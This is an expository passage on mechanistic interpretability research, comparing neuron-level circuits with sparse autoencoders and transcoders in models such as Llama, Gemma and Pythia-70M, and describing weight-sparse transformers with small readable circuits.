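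The way circuits were counted favored the SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations imperfectly, and its circuits could include the whole error vector as a single node. Neurons leave no such error because they are parts of the model itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found in the small model Pythia-70M that removing the error nodes of residual-stream SAEs severely damaged performance, while removing those of MLP and attention SAEs mattered less.

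Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Circuits found using activations were again about 100 times smaller than those found using outputs. They describe neurons as competitive with SAEs in these models, which is a weaker result than the near-perfect scores in Llama.

These findings correct an influential judgment that neurons are poor units for describing circuits. In Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE directions accounted for most of the model's ability to choose the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained these figures with the earlier study's setup, even though they ranked the units with RelP. A better ranking is therefore not enough if the units are badly chosen, though Pythia-70M also differs from Llama in size and design.

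Arora and colleagues did not include singular directions, principal components or random rotations of the neurons among the bases they compared. Their results show that neurons can match one kind of learned dictionary, but not whether neurons beat the SVD. Ahmad and colleagues trained masks over singular directions, but their results do not settle the question because they used a different model, different tasks and a different way of counting. A direct test would decompose the same activations in Llama, rank the resulting directions with RelP, and compare the sizes of the circuits.

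A list of 200 neurons is also not yet an explanation. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to hold faithfulness above 80 percent. This was better than the result with integrated gradients, but a diagram with that many connections is too large to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether neuron circuits can reveal steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already found these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separately trained network that replaces the MLP blocks with a large dictionary of directions, each of which can write to several later layers.

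For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues used automatically written descriptions of the neurons to pick out 23 with particularly relevant meanings, then sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice of answer in the expected way for every group except "state", five of the six in total. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

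The most important neuron in the "say a capital" group is neuron 8079 in layer 23. The description of its negative activations refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling this neuron's activation alone, by factors between 0 and 2, changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. For example, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", as one would expect if it had completed the first step but not the second.

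The interventions are better evidence than the six groups, because the researchers already knew which groups the Anthropic study had found and left out 234 of the 257 neurons when they drew their diagram. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand that were active at many tokens in every dataset. Little can be learned about a particular task from such neurons, but they may still be necessary for the model to work.

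Using neurons avoids one risk of the original method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small logical model whose workings were known, the dictionary can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting circuit gives the right answers but doesn't show how the model reached them.

A follow-up by the same team, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and labelling. For the Dallas question, steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, with a probability of 93.4 percent. Steering a group labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5 percent. Many of the automatic groups had labels about other states and hardly affected the output, so a sensible label doesn't show that a group influences the answer.

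### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

Arora and colleagues also gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose estimated effect on the answer depended on the answer's last digit. They measured this by the probability that a neuron's effect is larger for a random sum ending in a given digit than for a random sum ending in another digit, so 0.5 means no relationship.

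For each of the ten digits a sum can end in, a neuron scored above 0.9. One neuron in layer 28 scored 0.998 for sums ending in 2. A check for neurons that depend on the sum's remainder after division by other numbers found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, both of which follow from the last digit, but none for numbers such as 3 or 7. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be accidents of searching through many candidates.

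The neurons' descriptions would not have revealed their role in addition. For example, a neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about the format of years, with examples that end in 7. This description may be accurate for ordinary text, where years are common and additions are rare.

In the verb circuits, automatic descriptions can also miss what a neuron responds to. The researchers saw from the top examples for neuron 4140 in layer 17 that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description mentions words for "qualities or categories". RelP can find the neurons that matter for a task, but people still have to work out what those neurons do.

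### What learned dictionaries add

A small circuit for one task does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron could help choose a verb in one text and do something unrelated in another, and the circuit would look the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neurons on general text and compared them with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

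One test measured how easily a language model could tell the texts that activate a unit from other texts. For the strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder directions. The neurons scored noticeably lower than the transcoder directions when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Neurons in image classifiers had shown the same weakness.

Many transcoder directions were copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a direction as a copy if both its reading and writing weights closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, copies made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1 percent in the largest, but they accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all activations. Early layers had far fewer copies.

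The copies were also the most reliable part of the dictionary. When the researchers retrained a transcoder with 32,000 directions from a different random starting point, 9,800 directions reappeared, of which 7,600 were copies of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the copies alone matched the MLP block's local behaviour, measured by its derivatives, as well as the full transcoder did.

Some of the remaining directions represent things that no single neuron represents. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder direction fired on the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each have several meanings, and the transcoder combines a few neurons into a clean direction for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model itself uses such directions.

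They also found a reason why neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons. Keeping only the most active neurons in a block harms the model's predictions more than replacing the block with a transcoder does. But when a single trained linear map was applied to the remaining neurons' output, they reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the block's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

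### Transformers trained with few connections

Each neuron in Llama has thousands of connections, so even a short list of neurons is hard to turn into an explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this problem during training. Their November 2025 paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

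They trained these models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100 percent and shrank during the first half of training. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also gives the residual stream preferred coordinates, because rotating it would turn the sparse matrices into dense ones.

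The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still did the task well, with everything else fixed at its average. At equal accuracy on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task.

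One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, counting positions where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream as nodes:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
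3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this description to predict two kinds of input that would make the model fail. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average and makes the model close a simple list twice. A very long nested list dilutes the average, and the model then writes one bracket where it should write two. Both predictions were correct, which supports the description much more strongly than a plausible label would.

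These are favourable examples. The researchers chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

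They therefore tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second edit, involving the colon at the end of a line of code, worked less well.

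*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated Gao and colleagues' main results on sparse models but presented evidence that the small circuits do not match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues also call fixing nodes at their averages an imperfect test. The same concern applies to the circuits in Llama, since Arora and colleagues used the same kind of ablation.

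Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked what the parts of sparse models do across all text instead of in one task. They set single weights in MLP blocks to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as near verbs of speaking. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 percent.

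On new text, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed the test, as did 9.6 percent in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5 percent for a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model, and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70M. Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, but most non-zero weights still had no short description that held up. Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.
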